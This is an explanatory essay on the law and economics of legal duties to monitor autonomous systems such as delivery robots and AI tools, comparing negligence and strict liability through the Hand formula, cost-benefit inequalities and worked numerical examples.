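# The duty to monitor autonomous systems: whether legal obligations on users produce efficient oversight

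## What a duty to monitor is, and how economists judge accident law

A duty to monitor is a legal obligation on the person or organisation using an autonomous system to watch it, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Airline pilots have this duty while the autopilot flies, as do drivers whose cars steer themselves but still need supervision. Legislators and courts now impose the same duty as robots and AI systems take over more work, reasoning that a person who can see a machine's errors can prevent some of the harm. But monitoring takes time and attention, so economists who study accident law ask when the duty prevents enough harm to justify that effort, and which liability rules lead people to carry it out.

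A pending lawsuit in Arizona involves most of the elements of a duty to monitor. A woman alleges that a food delivery robot knocked her to the ground in the fall of 2023, while she was working as a parking attendant in a garage at Arizona State University. She has sued the robot's operator, Starship Technologies, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that her suit also alleges the robot struck her repeatedly. If these allegations are true, the later blows matter more here than the first, because someone watching the robot could have stopped it after the first collision, even if perhaps nobody could have prevented that one in time.

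Such accidents involve a developer, who designs, sells and maintains the system; a user, who puts it to work and can monitor it; and often a third-party victim. Starship is both developer and user. In a warehouse, the roles are usually separate. Suppose one company builds a robot, another buys and uses it, and the robot hits a visiting lorry driver. A court then has to decide what the warehouse company should have done while the robot was moving.

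### The duty and its neighbours

A duty to monitor requires the user of an autonomous system to spend effort detecting and correcting the system's errors, either while the system works or before anyone acts on its output. A user who breaches the duty faces liability or a penalty, which distinguishes it from ordinary prudence.

A duty to monitor a machine is different from a duty to operate it carefully. A warehouse manager who overloads a robot, or sends it down an aisle full of people, has operated it badly even if she watches its every move. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) presents an economic model of a robot with two modes. Under human control, the user's alertness, sobriety and obedience to the driving code lower the risk of an accident. In autonomous mode, only the developer's maintenance lowers it, through software updates and better infrastructure.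 Monitoring falls between these modes because the machine makes the decisions, but a person can still lower the risk by watching it.

Maintenance works on a longer timescale than monitoring. On 26 October 2026 a Starship robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were hurt. Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, and rerouted its robots away from the junction, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Stopping that robot at the kerb would have been monitoring, while rerouting the fleet is closer to maintenance because it changes what the robots do on later trips. Only whoever controls the software can reroute the fleet.

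A developer with a duty to warn must tell the user which errors to look for. Monitoring may be hopeless without that warning, but giving it is not itself monitoring. In a proposal for robot liability, the legal scholar Rachum Twaig (2020) separates the duty to monitor from the duties to build in an emergency brake and to support and patch the robot after sale. A duty to inform potential victims follows once monitoring is in place. The monitoring duty he proposes is wider than the user's, since it can also fall on a designer who can build in software that detects unusual behaviour.

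An emergency brake by itself gives the user only a right to intervene, so a user who never uses it breaches no duty. Rachum Twaig points out that using it may also be negligent if the user shuts the system down carelessly, especially from a distance.

### Where the duty comes from

A duty to monitor can come from a court's standard of care, from a statute, or from a contract or instruction manual. The best-known judicial example involves the Anna C, a barge that was moored in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour on 4 January 1944. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines, and shortly afterwards she broke adrift with five other barges and struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near her bottom. Two tugs came to help with pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank. Her attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke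 loose.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the barge's owner should have had a bargee, or attendant, aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner could still recover the collision damage in full, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines. But the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because a bargee on board would have gone below, found the hole and called for help. By the same reasoning, a user who fails to watch a robot should be liable only for the harm that watching would have prevented.

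A contract can create a duty to monitor before any court considers the matter. The charter of the Anna C included the services of a bargee, apparently from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., and the barge broke loose at about 2 p.m. A robot developer's manual can likewise make supervision a condition of use. But contracts mostly bind the people who made them, so a stranger injured by the robot will usually have to rely on a statute or on the court's standard. The manual may still help the stranger as evidence of what a careful user would have done.

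Statutory duties are newer. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives two examples. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a Californian proposal would require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. Htin objects that such laws put a person in place without ensuring that the person can oversee the system.

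### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, the default rule for accidents, an injurer pays only if they took less than the legally required care. The victim has to prove that the injurer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Rachum Twaig expects courts to generally accept that developers, operators and users of robots owe care to the people a robot might hurt. Breach and causation are harder to prove, because a robot may do something that no developer, operator or user could foresee. A duty to monitor makes breach somewhat easier to prove, because the court can ask whether the user was watching rather than whether the user could have predicted the particular error.

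Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful they were. American law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Rachum Twaig doubts that most robots fall into this category, because they may well turn out safer than the people they replace and will soon be common. A strictly liable user has no standard of care to meet, and so technically has no duty to monitor. They still have a reason to monitor, because preventing an accident saves them from paying for it.

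Product liability makes producers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. In the United States it is only partly strict, though lawyers often describe it as strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that liability remains strict, with no need to prove fault, for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its own design, but has drifted towards negligence for defective designs and warnings. The victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed in the first case, and that the warning was inadequate in the second. European law asks whether the product was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. Under either approach a robot can injure someone without being defective, and what its user did then becomes important. Rachum Twaig also identifies a gap in developers' liability, since American product liability does not cover pure services and companies increasingly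 supply robots as a service.

When more than one party is responsible for an accident, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them, and whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the others. In the barge case, the owner of the Anna C could collect all the collision damage from the Grace Line, the company that had chartered the tug. The Grace Line could then claim half of it back from the tug's owner, but only out of a fund that shipping law capped. If the fund ran short, the Grace Line, not the barge's owner, bore the difference. Under the same rule, a solvent user of a robot may end up paying for a bankrupt developer's mistakes, or a solvent developer for a bankrupt user's.

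### The economist's test

Economists judge all these rules by one quantity, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm that remains. Suppose the user monitors with intensity x, at a cost c(x). The probability of an accident is q(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society then bears

c(x) + q(x)h.

More monitoring raises the first term and lowers the second. Monitoring is efficient when the sum is smallest, which happens where c′(x) = −q′(x)h. At that level, one more unit of monitoring costs as much as the expected harm it prevents. Less monitoring allows accidents that would cost less to prevent than the harm they are expected to cause, while more takes attention away from better uses. Langlais and Li use this expression for the user's care in driving a robot and a matching one for the developer's maintenance. They also count the benefits of using robots and the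 cost of research. A full account must include the benefits because a society could avoid every robot accident by having no robots.

Hand's opinion in the barge case contains a simpler version for courts. A precaution is required when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss if it happens, L. Suppose watching a warehouse robot for a shift costs $50 and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 injury. The expected loss is $100, so a user who doesn't watch the robot is negligent. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $10, and the user could reasonably choose not to watch. The relevant P is only the part of the risk that watching removes, which is smaller than the whole risk if watchers miss things.

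All three quantities can vary. Hand noted that the danger grows when a storm threatens or when a harbour is crowded and barges are constantly on the move, and he left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. He also considered the burden on the watcher, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". New technology can lower that burden, B. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of tugboat operators, who had a duty to monitor weather warnings once radio receivers became available, whatever the custom of the trade.

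Rachum Twaig argues that with unpredictable robots, neither the parties beforehand nor the court afterwards can say much about P, L or even which precautions exist. He proposes fixing some precautions in advance, including monitoring. A party who skips them is presumed negligent; if the party has complied, the victim must prove negligence in the usual way. Monitoring suits this scheme because an alarm can flag odd behaviour even if no one understands the cause. But whoever writes the rule must still decide how much monitoring to demand, which requires at least rough estimates of the same quantities.

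*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, models AI systems that produce false output and finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if it induces them to monitor.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

A watcher's task depends on whether the system acts by itself. Langlais and Li separate "performative" algorithms, which gather and analyse information and then act autonomously, from "advisory" ones, which support a human decision-maker. A delivery robot is performative, while software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor is advisory.

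When an acting system makes an error, harm follows unless the user notices and intervenes in the time left, which at a pedestrian crossing may be a second or two. An advisory system causes harm only if a person adopts its output, so monitoring it means checking the output before acting on it. The user often has hours to do this, and the hard part is judging whether the advice is right. The law also treats the two situations differently, because in the advisory case a human decision comes between the machine's error and the injury.

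Having time to check is of little use to someone who cannot tell good output from bad. Htin gives the example of a hospital whose software finds tumours from image patterns that no human eye can see. The clinician cannot verify the finding by looking, so B, the burden of precaution, "effectively approaches infinity", and the Hand formula either gives no usable answer or excuses her altogether. That goes too far as a general claim, since she could still order a biopsy or a second scan, at a high but finite cost. The example does show that the relevant burden is the cost of an effective check, which may require more than a glance at the screen.

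Some rules turn a system that acts into one that advises. The Californian proposal would make an acting system wait for human approval, so the person approving would be in the position of someone receiving advice. The wait gives that person time to check, but it also removes some of the speed the user wanted from the system.

### What the efficiency test leaves out

Adding up costs does not show who should bear them. If watching a robot would cost more than the harm it would prevent, a user who does not watch is behaving efficiently and, under negligence, owes nothing to a person the robot injures. That person is left with a broken wrist, while the benefits of the arrangement go mainly to others. Economists treat a payment from user to victim as a transfer, which affects total cost only by changing behaviour or the cost of running the courts.

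Many lawyers think this misses the purpose of tort law. On the corrective-justice view, an injurer who has violated a duty owed to the victim must repair the wrong, whether or not the payment deters anyone. Rachum Twaig observes that this view also leaves the loss with the victim where no such duty existed, and he rejects David Vladeck's claim that every harm from AI should be compensated. Generous awards can also be unfair, because if developers pay for every injury and raise their prices to cover it, careful users subsidise careless ones.

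Other writers give compensation more weight. *Acting with AI* (2026), which mostly defends liability based on fault, concedes that strict liability serves victims better where evidence of how the person and the machine interacted is unavailable. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, supports a scheme modelled on workers' compensation for only some uses of AI, both to deter accidents and to distribute risk more fairly. Such schemes can compensate victims but weaken deterrence. Compulsory no-fault insurance pays victims without any inquiry into who was watching, and critics of the existing schemes for cars argue that they may therefore lead to more accidents.

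## When watching an autonomous system is worth its cost

A user often has only two options, to check a system's work or to leave it alone, and the efficiency test then reduces to one inequality. Let p be the chance that a task contains an error, h the harm the error does if nobody corrects it, d the chance that a check catches it in time, and k the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected harm is ph. With one, the total is the cost of the check plus the harm from errors it misses, or k + p(1 − d)h. Checking is therefore cheaper when

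p × d × h > k.

Suppose an error causes harm of h = 1,000, a check catches a share d = 80% of errors, and each check costs k = 5. If the system errs once in 100 tasks, a check prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 of expected harm, which is more than it costs. If the system errs once in 1,000 tasks, the same check prevents only 0.8, which is 4.2 less than it costs. The break-even error rate is k/(dh), which here is 5/800, or 0.625%.

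Factories have a simpler version of this rule for incoming parts. As Baudin (2017) explains, the statistician W. Edwards Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, and none if it is below. In the example, Deming's ratio would put the break-even rate at 0.5%, because it assumes that inspectors catch every defect.

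The inequality implies that users should watch a system less as it improves, even though some errors will then get through. The system that errs once in 1,000 tasks has an expected cost of 1 per task when unwatched, compared with 7 for the system that errs once in 100, even when every task is checked.

### Corrections, false alarms and timing

Catching an error is worth less than h if correcting it is costly or might fail. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, checks the result, and redoes the task by hand after finding an error. In the paper's numerical example, failure leaves the worker 14 worse off than success. But the second attempt succeeds three times in four and can cost as much as 5, so catching the error may be worth as little as 14 × 0.75 − 5 = 5.5.

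If the user could do the task by hand, checking is also not worthwhile above a certain error rate. In the example with 1,000 of harm, suppose a person could do the task without error for 30. If the system errs on fewer than about 0.64% of tasks, the user should let it run unchecked. Above about 11%, the user should do the task by hand, because too many errors slip past the check.

Huang and colleagues find that behaviour changes abruptly at such boundaries, so a tiny difference in two workers' ability to detect errors can lead one to check the system's output and the other to accept whatever it produces. A worker who loses less from an error than the employer does may also stop checking too soon, even if attentive and perfectly rational. The same gap between private and total harm can justify a legal duty to monitor a robot, since much of the harm it causes falls on strangers.

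False alarms add a cost. If the watcher stops a fraction f of correct tasks, and each needless stop costs a, checking pays only when pdh > k + (1 − p)fa. In the example with one error in 100, if a needless stop costs 100 and the watcher stops 5% of correct tasks, false alarms add almost 5 to the cost of each check. The check then costs nearly 10 instead of 5, which is more than the 8 of harm it prevents.

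Timing affects d because d counts only the errors a user notices in time to correct. If a warehouse worker notices 80% of a robot's errors but reaches the stop button in time for only a quarter of those, d is 20% rather than 80%, and the break-even error rate rises from 0.625% to 2.5%.

Users can sometimes choose when to check a system's work. Watching during the work avoids the delay of approving each action beforehand, but it gives the user less time to react. Checking afterward is good enough for a draft contract that nobody has signed, but it is too late to prevent a collision. As they gain experience, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

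### Checking a sample

If every task carries the same risk, checking half of them gives half the gain of checking them all, so a user who gains from checking should check everything. Checking only a sample makes sense when tasks differ, or when the user doesn't know the error rate.

Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 900 are routine, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and 100 are unusual, with an error rate of 1 in 20. The average error rate is 0.59%, just below the break-even rate, so checking everything would lose 280. Checking only the unusual tasks would gain 3,500. A legal duty to check all output would be wasteful here, as would a rule that excused users from checking because the average error rate was low.

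The user needs a way to tell which tasks are risky. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When the models gave only answers, a reviewer had to check all the output to keep the remaining errors within 1%, because nothing showed which answers were doubtful. When the models also had to give their sources and confidence levels, the reviewer could check the least confident answers first, and the share needing review fell to 49%. The remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. But stated confidence is useful only if it tracks accuracy, and in summaries of long documents it separated right from wrong barely better than chance.

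A check also costs less if the reviewer knows where to look. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews of American food-assistance payments before the money goes out. Caseworkers and applicants make most of these errors, and software helps to find them, but the same reasoning applies to checking an autonomous system. Ranking cases by risk alone leaves reviewers to search each file. In the median state, that approach cost about seven times as much as combining the ranking with AI flags that pointed to particular discrepancies.

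That result rests on Chohlas-Wood's assumption that the software flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that one flag in five is false. Nobody has yet shown that it works this well on real cases. He also warns that false flags could lead to burdensome document requests for applicants. Some errors, such as omitting wages from a job the applicant never disclosed, leave no trace in the file, so d is zero for them however long the reviewer spends on the flags.

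Sampling can also reveal the error rate. Suppose a user knows only that a system errs either once in 100 tasks or once in 1,000. If the user checks 400 tasks, with an 80% chance of catching each error, and finds none, the higher rate is unlikely. It would produce that result only about 4% of the time, compared with 73% for the lower rate. The 400 checks cost 2,000, which the user recovers by skipping checks on about the next 500 tasks. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) works out the lowest cost of such a test. Its procedure uses cheap AI assessments where they are informative enough, sends other items to a person, and stops once there is sufficient evidence. The user should keep sampling afterwards, because a software update can change the error rate.

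### Faults that every copy shares

Copies of a system that run the same software usually share its faults, so a user who finds one can prevent accidents elsewhere. After the collision in Tallinn, for example, Starship rerouted all its robots away from the junction. If a report lets the developer fix a fault that would have caused 20 more accidents, each doing 1,000 of harm, catching that error is worth 21,000. A check costing 5 is then worthwhile even if the system errs only once in about 3,400 tasks.

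A second report of the same fault adds little, so not every user has to watch closely. But users gain almost nothing from preventing other people's accidents, so each may leave the watching to someone else. Even a user who finds a fault may not report it. Htin notes that records of AI failures can stay hidden in users' internal logs or behind non-disclosure agreements. He would require users to report major failures and near misses to a central database. The reports would help courts estimate P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, more accurately. They would also make a fault foreseeable, so a developer who left it unpatched could be negligent.

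### Who can monitor most cheaply

Even if a check is worth making, someone other than the user may be able to make it for less. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, quote the test that he and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972. A court asks which party was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on the result. The court does not have to decide whether that party should have prevented the accident, which Hand's formula would require.

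An Italian case from 2003 shows how the test works. A girl was badly injured when she fell against the glass wall of a school gym. The court in Venice placed the cost on the school authorities, partly because they were best able to control the risk. They could have fitted unbreakable glass, while the girl could have protected herself only by skipping the class.

*Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues that developers have a similar advantage when one design change replaces the vigilance of many users. If 10,000 users each make one check a day, costing 5 per check, they spend 50,000 a day. If a developer spends 2 million on better software that makes those checks unnecessary, users save that much in 40 days. Htin likewise argues that making a system easier to interpret during training costs far less than the oversight it would otherwise require from every user, though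 he gives no figures. The argument is weaker for local hazards. A developer watching a whole fleet remotely may spot a pattern no single user could see, but may not know that a visiting driver has just walked into the aisle.

A machine may be a cheaper and better monitor than either of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the agent's requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Human review therefore stopped about one twenty-fourth as many dangerous commands with the automated check in place as it did alone. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects.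 The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

When a machine is the best monitor, the user's duty may be to install one and keep it working. Financial regulation already requires automated filters on trades and automated monitoring of transactions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Regulators took action against the Australian bank Westpac and the casino company Crown for lacking adequate automated systems. The legal duty still falls on people, whose capacity to supervise is limited.

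Calabresi's approach works less well if the parties cannot tell in advance which of them a court will choose. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, model accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Care by one party reduces the expected liability of both, but the careful party bears the whole cost, so both take too little care. Fines for breaking a rule of conduct avoid this problem because they apply whether or not an accident happens. This supports setting a duty to monitor in advance, provided that the regulator chooses the right party and level of care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator, setting aside problems such as capture by private interests. The problem of too little care is also less severe between a developer and a business user, who can divide the work by contract, than between strangers.

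Logue argues that liability should depend on the kind of harm. For physical injuries, he regards the businesses that make and deploy AI systems as the cheapest avoiders who respond to liability. Consumers respond poorly, partly because of cognitive biases and partly because their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products. Businesses can also insure against these injuries and include the cost in their prices. For financial and legal AI, the developer or adviser may still be the cheapest avoider of negligent advice. But much of the remaining risk in financial advice is uninsurable because it comes from market movements that hit many clients at once. He would therefore hold these businesses responsible for poor advice and failures of execution, but not for every loss.

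This argument against a duty to monitor applies more strongly to consumers than to businesses that use AI, since Logue groups those businesses with the developers. It also depends on the price of insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual case for strict enterprise liability ignores how much such liability would add to the cost of compensating injuries through insurance.

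### When to put the duty on the user

A duty to monitor makes sense for users who can see an error, understand that it is one, and act in time, all at a lower cost than the developer would face. The harm prevented must also be worth more than the check costs. The probabilities of seeing, understanding and acting multiply to give d, so a user who manages each of them nine times in ten catches about 73% of errors, and a user who can never manage one of them catches none. Even when a user meets all these conditions, liability has to induce them to monitor, as De Chiara, Manna and Singh stress.

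One of Ahuja's tasks meets the conditions. The tool must determine whether a closing balance follows from an opening balance and a list of 15 to 24 transactions and, if not, give the size of the discrepancy. An employee of the firm has the documents, can do the arithmetic, and can finish before anyone relies on the answer, whereas the developer would first have to obtain the firm's records. Across the four models, the tools got about a fifth of the answers wrong. At that error rate, a check that costs 5 and catches 80% of errors is worthwhile if an error causes more than about 31 in harm. The most accurate model was wrong only 1.4% of the time, which raises the threshold to about 446. A duty that suits users of the weaker tools may therefore be excessive for users of the best one.

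A passenger in a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal does not meet the conditions. As *Mind the Gaps* (2025) argues, someone who has no controls cannot intervene and so cannot be responsible for the driving. The passenger may see a lorry ahead and understand the danger, but d is still zero. A duty to watch the road would use up the passenger's attention and prevent no accidents. An emergency stop button would change this for slow failures, such as a car stuck on a level crossing, but probably not when a child runs into the road.

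### When the system outruns its user

The inequality also clarifies the case of the tumour-finding software, which Htin uses in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* to argue that human oversight can fail the Hand test. Looking at the scan takes little effort, but its d is close to zero. The break-even error rate, k/(dh), rises without limit as d approaches zero, so Htin is right that a duty to check by eye would be pointless.

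A biopsy costs more but detects a much larger share of false findings. Suppose it costs 500 and exposes 95% of false findings, and each one it exposes prevents an unnecessary operation that would do 50,000 of harm. The biopsy is then worth its cost if more than about 1% of the software's findings are false. The hospital can estimate that percentage by comparing a sample of findings with later biopsy results, even if no clinician can tell by looking whether a particular finding is false. The case is therefore stronger for requiring the hospital to measure the software's errors than for requiring each clinician to catch them.

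Htin also warns that the law may demand a task people cannot perform reliably, and so put everyone who operates the system in breach. This objection is fair against a statute that requires effective oversight whatever the cost. It has less force against negligence, because a user who omits a check that would cost more than it saved has not been careless. The danger under negligence, which he also discusses, is hindsight. Once someone has been hurt, the error may look obvious, and a court may overestimate the user's chance of catching it.

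His remedy is to make oversight easier. Organisations using AI would have to train staff for the system's failures and choose tools that show when they are working outside familiar conditions. Both measures should raise d. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the law would presume its developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency. This defence seems too generous, since a developer could document every step and still sell a system whose errors users cannot detect. A better test would be to plant errors in the system's output and count how many users catch.

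## What negligence and strict liability ask of a user

Much of the harm a robot may do is to strangers, so its user needs a legal reason to watch it. Negligence and strict liability provide one in different ways.

Suppose that only the user can reduce the risk. The developer cannot make the robot any safer, and a visitor to the warehouse can do nothing to avoid it. An accident does 10,000 of harm. If nobody watches, the chance of an accident is 1% an hour. With n checks an hour, it falls to 1% divided by (1 + n). Each check costs 2, so the total cost per hour is

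2n + 100/(1 + n).

| Checks an hour | Cost of checks | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| 5 | 10 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 12.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.1 | 29.1 |

The total of checking costs and expected harm is lowest at six checks. The sixth check prevents about 2.4 of expected harm, which is more than it costs, but a seventh would prevent only about 1.8, which is less than it costs.

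Under strict liability, the user pays for the checks and for all the harm, so the user's costs equal society's, and six checks minimize them. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would require six checks. A user who makes them pays 12 and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Dropping one check would save 2 but expose the user to liability for 16.7 of expected harm. Six checks remain the user's best choice even if, as in the barge case, a careless user pays only for the harm that proper watching would have prevented, because the sixth check costs 2 and prevents 2.4 of expected harm.

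### Running the system too often

Both rules lead the user to make six checks, but the user pays about 26.3 an hour under strict liability and only 12 under negligence. The difference of 14.3 is the expected harm that remains despite careful monitoring, which the victims bear under negligence.

Suppose an hour of the robot's work is worth 20 to the user. Under negligence, the user gains 8 by running it, although society loses 6.3. Under strict liability, the user would bear that loss of 6.3, so they leave the robot off. Negligence leads to overuse whenever the hour is worth between 12 and 26.3. A court could in theory prevent this by treating such use as negligent, but it would have to know what each hour was worth to the user.

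Strict liability can have the opposite fault when other people benefit from the system. If the robot carries medicines around a hospital and each hour brings patients an extra benefit of 10, society gains 3.7 from running it. A strictly liable user still switches it off, because the user receives only 20 of the benefit. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, treat medicine as such an activity, because doctors seem to be paid less than their work is worth to others. Making only robot users strictly liable could also increase the number of accidents if the user would otherwise send out a forklift driver who injures more people.

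Strict liability also works badly if the user cannot pay for the full harm. A user with only 3,000 to lose would make three checks, because preventing harm beyond that sum saves them nothing. They would spend 6 an hour on checks and 7.5 in expected payments, for a total of 13.5. Under negligence, the same user would make all six checks, because these cost only 12 an hour.

### What a court has to find out

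Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only that the robot caused the harm and how large the harm was. Under negligence, it must also decide how many checks the user should have made. It should weigh the cost of each additional check against the harm that check prevents, but it can easily compare totals instead. Twenty checks an hour may look reasonable because they cost 40 and prevent about 95 in expected harm, but the last 14 cost 28 and prevent less than 10.

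If the court sets the standard too low, the user has no reason to exceed it. A standard of two checks leaves 33.3 of expected harm and a total cost of 37.3. If the standard is too high, the user may make more checks than are worthwhile. Ten checks cost 20, which is cheaper than paying for accidents, so the user makes all ten, and the total cost to society is about 2.8 higher than with six. At 14 checks, compliance costs 28, and the user does better to make six and pay for any resulting harm. A high enough standard therefore has the same effect as strict liability.

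Hindsight can raise the standard. If a judge who has just heard how a robot crushed someone's foot estimates the risk of leaving it unwatched at 2% instead of 1%, she will calculate that the user should have made nine checks. Users who expect this will make nine, at a cost of 18, although the last three are not worth making.

Users may also not know how many checks a court will require. If a user thinks four, six and eight checks are equally likely standards, the cheapest course is to make eight and be sure of meeting the standard. If the user thinks a court is equally likely to require two or twenty, making twenty is too expensive, and the cheapest course is to make four. Uncertainty can therefore produce too much monitoring or too little, though Cooter and Porat think too much is more likely.

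Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, objects that predictions of excessive care assume a careless person pays for all the harm, including harm that care would not have prevented. If courts exclude that harm, liability no longer jumps when the user falls just short of the standard. The user who expected the standard to be four, six or eight checks would then make five, not eight. Cooter's reply to this argument is that courts often lack the information to separate the two kinds of harm.

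### Proving that someone was watching

A court must also determine how much monitoring took place. A log can show when an employee opened the control screen, a camera can show that she was at her desk, and an eye tracker can show where she was looking, but none of them proves that she was paying attention. If a court counts only what these devices record, the user can satisfy it with six inattentive glances, which take less effort than six real checks and prevent no harm. A strictly liable user has no reason to do this, because appearing to monitor does not reduce the damages the user owes.

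Even a complete record may not settle causation. In the warehouse example, the accident risk is 0.25% an hour with three checks and about 0.14% with six, so the three missing checks would have prevented only about 43% of the accidents that happen with three. Because that is less than half, a victim who must show that proper monitoring would *probably* have prevented the accident always loses. A user can therefore make three checks, pay 6 and never owe damages.

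Cooter and Porat describe the same difficulty with a driver whose poor preparation raises the chance of an accident from 3% to 4%. The remedies they consider include presuming that the carelessness caused the accident and awarding the victim a share of the loss, which would be 25% for their driver and 43% in the warehouse. With proportional awards, a user pays about 16.7 an hour in total when making three checks and 12 when making six, and so prefers to make six. A detailed log may make such averages unnecessary, for example by showing that a warning light came on 20 minutes before the accident and that a check was due ten minutes after the light came on.

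When there is no record at all, American courts can apply res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident. Grady notes that courts apply it when a commercial airliner crashes, even if the aircraft has vanished without trace, and the airline can answer by showing that it was careful. The doctrine could help someone hit by a robot whose user kept no logs, but only if accidents of that kind usually result from missed checks. This would be hard to show for a new system, which may often fail even when someone is watching it properly.

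### Why careful people still lapse

Monitoring has to be repeated for as long as the system runs, unlike the precautions in most economic models of accidents. Grady distinguished durable precautions, which protect people for a long time after a single act, from nondurable ones, which someone must remember to take each time. Buying a modern dialysis machine is a durable precaution, while checking the patient's connection to it is a nondurable one.

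Even a very reliable person who remembers 98% of checks will miss at least one in about 62% of eight-hour shifts if six checks are due every hour. Driving involves the same kind of repetition. According to figures published in 1962 and cited by Grady, the average driver made one error every two miles but had only one collision every 61,000 miles.

Grady distinguishes the rate of precaution that the law requires from the rate at which people comply. Under Hand's formula, the law might require one inspection of an aircraft's cargo door before each take-off. A reasonable inspector will still forget once or twice in a career, because perfect consistency has a cost beyond that of the inspections themselves. *Technology & Torts*, a draft by De Mot and Depoorter (2010), gives a numerical example. A nurse has to check a machine 500 times, at $100 a check, and each missed check carries a 2% chance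 of $100,000 in harm. Training that costs $5,000 makes the nurse 99% reliable, while training that costs $25,000 prevents all lapses. The total cost, including expected harm, is $64,500 with the cheaper training and $75,000 with the more expensive training. The cheaper training is therefore more efficient, even though the nurse misses five checks.

Courts usually treat each such lapse as negligence anyway. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.*, an employee had to brake every roller-coaster car as it approached a curve. He missed one, the car left the track, and the court held that the miss was negligent in itself. Grady calls this a "pocket of strict liability" because people are liable even for errors that aren't worth the effort to eliminate. He believes most courts expect perfect compliance, though he calls his evidence modest. He knew of no driver who had escaped liability for running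 a red light by calling it an innocent mistake.

Under negligence, a user's expected cost depends on how often they lapse. In the warehouse, suppose a check is due every ten minutes, and the user pays for any accident in an hour when they missed a check. A user who never forgets bears a cost of 12 an hour, while one who remembers 98% of checks bears about 13.7. A user who remembers 90% bears about 19, roughly halfway between 12 and the cost under strict liability. This reduces overuse, because the forgetful user will no longer run the robot for an hour that is worth only 18.

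Courts forgive some lapses. In *Myers v. Beem*, a lawyer forgot to file his client's claim in time, admitted he had "screwed up", and still won before a jury. Cooter and Porat describe a Minnesota police officer who looked away from the traffic to hang up his radio microphone and hit the car in front. The jury found him not negligent, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. Courts also expect less of people in sudden emergencies they did not cause. That may help a user whose system fails without warning, but not one who missed the warning because they were looking at a phone.

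According to Cooter and Porat, courts are more lenient with doctors for errors of judgment than for errors of execution. If courts treat users the same way, they will be more lenient with a user who studies a system's output and wrongly accepts it than with one who forgets to look.

### Whether to excuse a reasonable lapse

Cooter and Porat would extend this lenience. They separate "first-order" precaution, which directly affects the chance of an accident, from "second-order" precaution, which makes a lapse less likely. Their example is a motorist who aims for 65 miles an hour where the limit is 70, drifts to 73 and crashes. He was careless at that moment, though he may have slept well, taken breaks and watched the speedometer. For someone monitoring a robot, checking it is first-order precaution, while resting, setting reminders and keeping shifts short are second-order.

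Under their proposed defence, a user who lapsed would owe nothing if they could prove that their second-order precautions were reasonable. The burden of proof matters because it determines whether users keep evidence of those precautions. If courts ignore the precautions, users have no legal reason to record them. If the victim must prove that the precautions were unreasonable, a user who keeps no records wins. If the user must prove that they were reasonable, keeping records becomes worthwhile as long as it is cheap enough.

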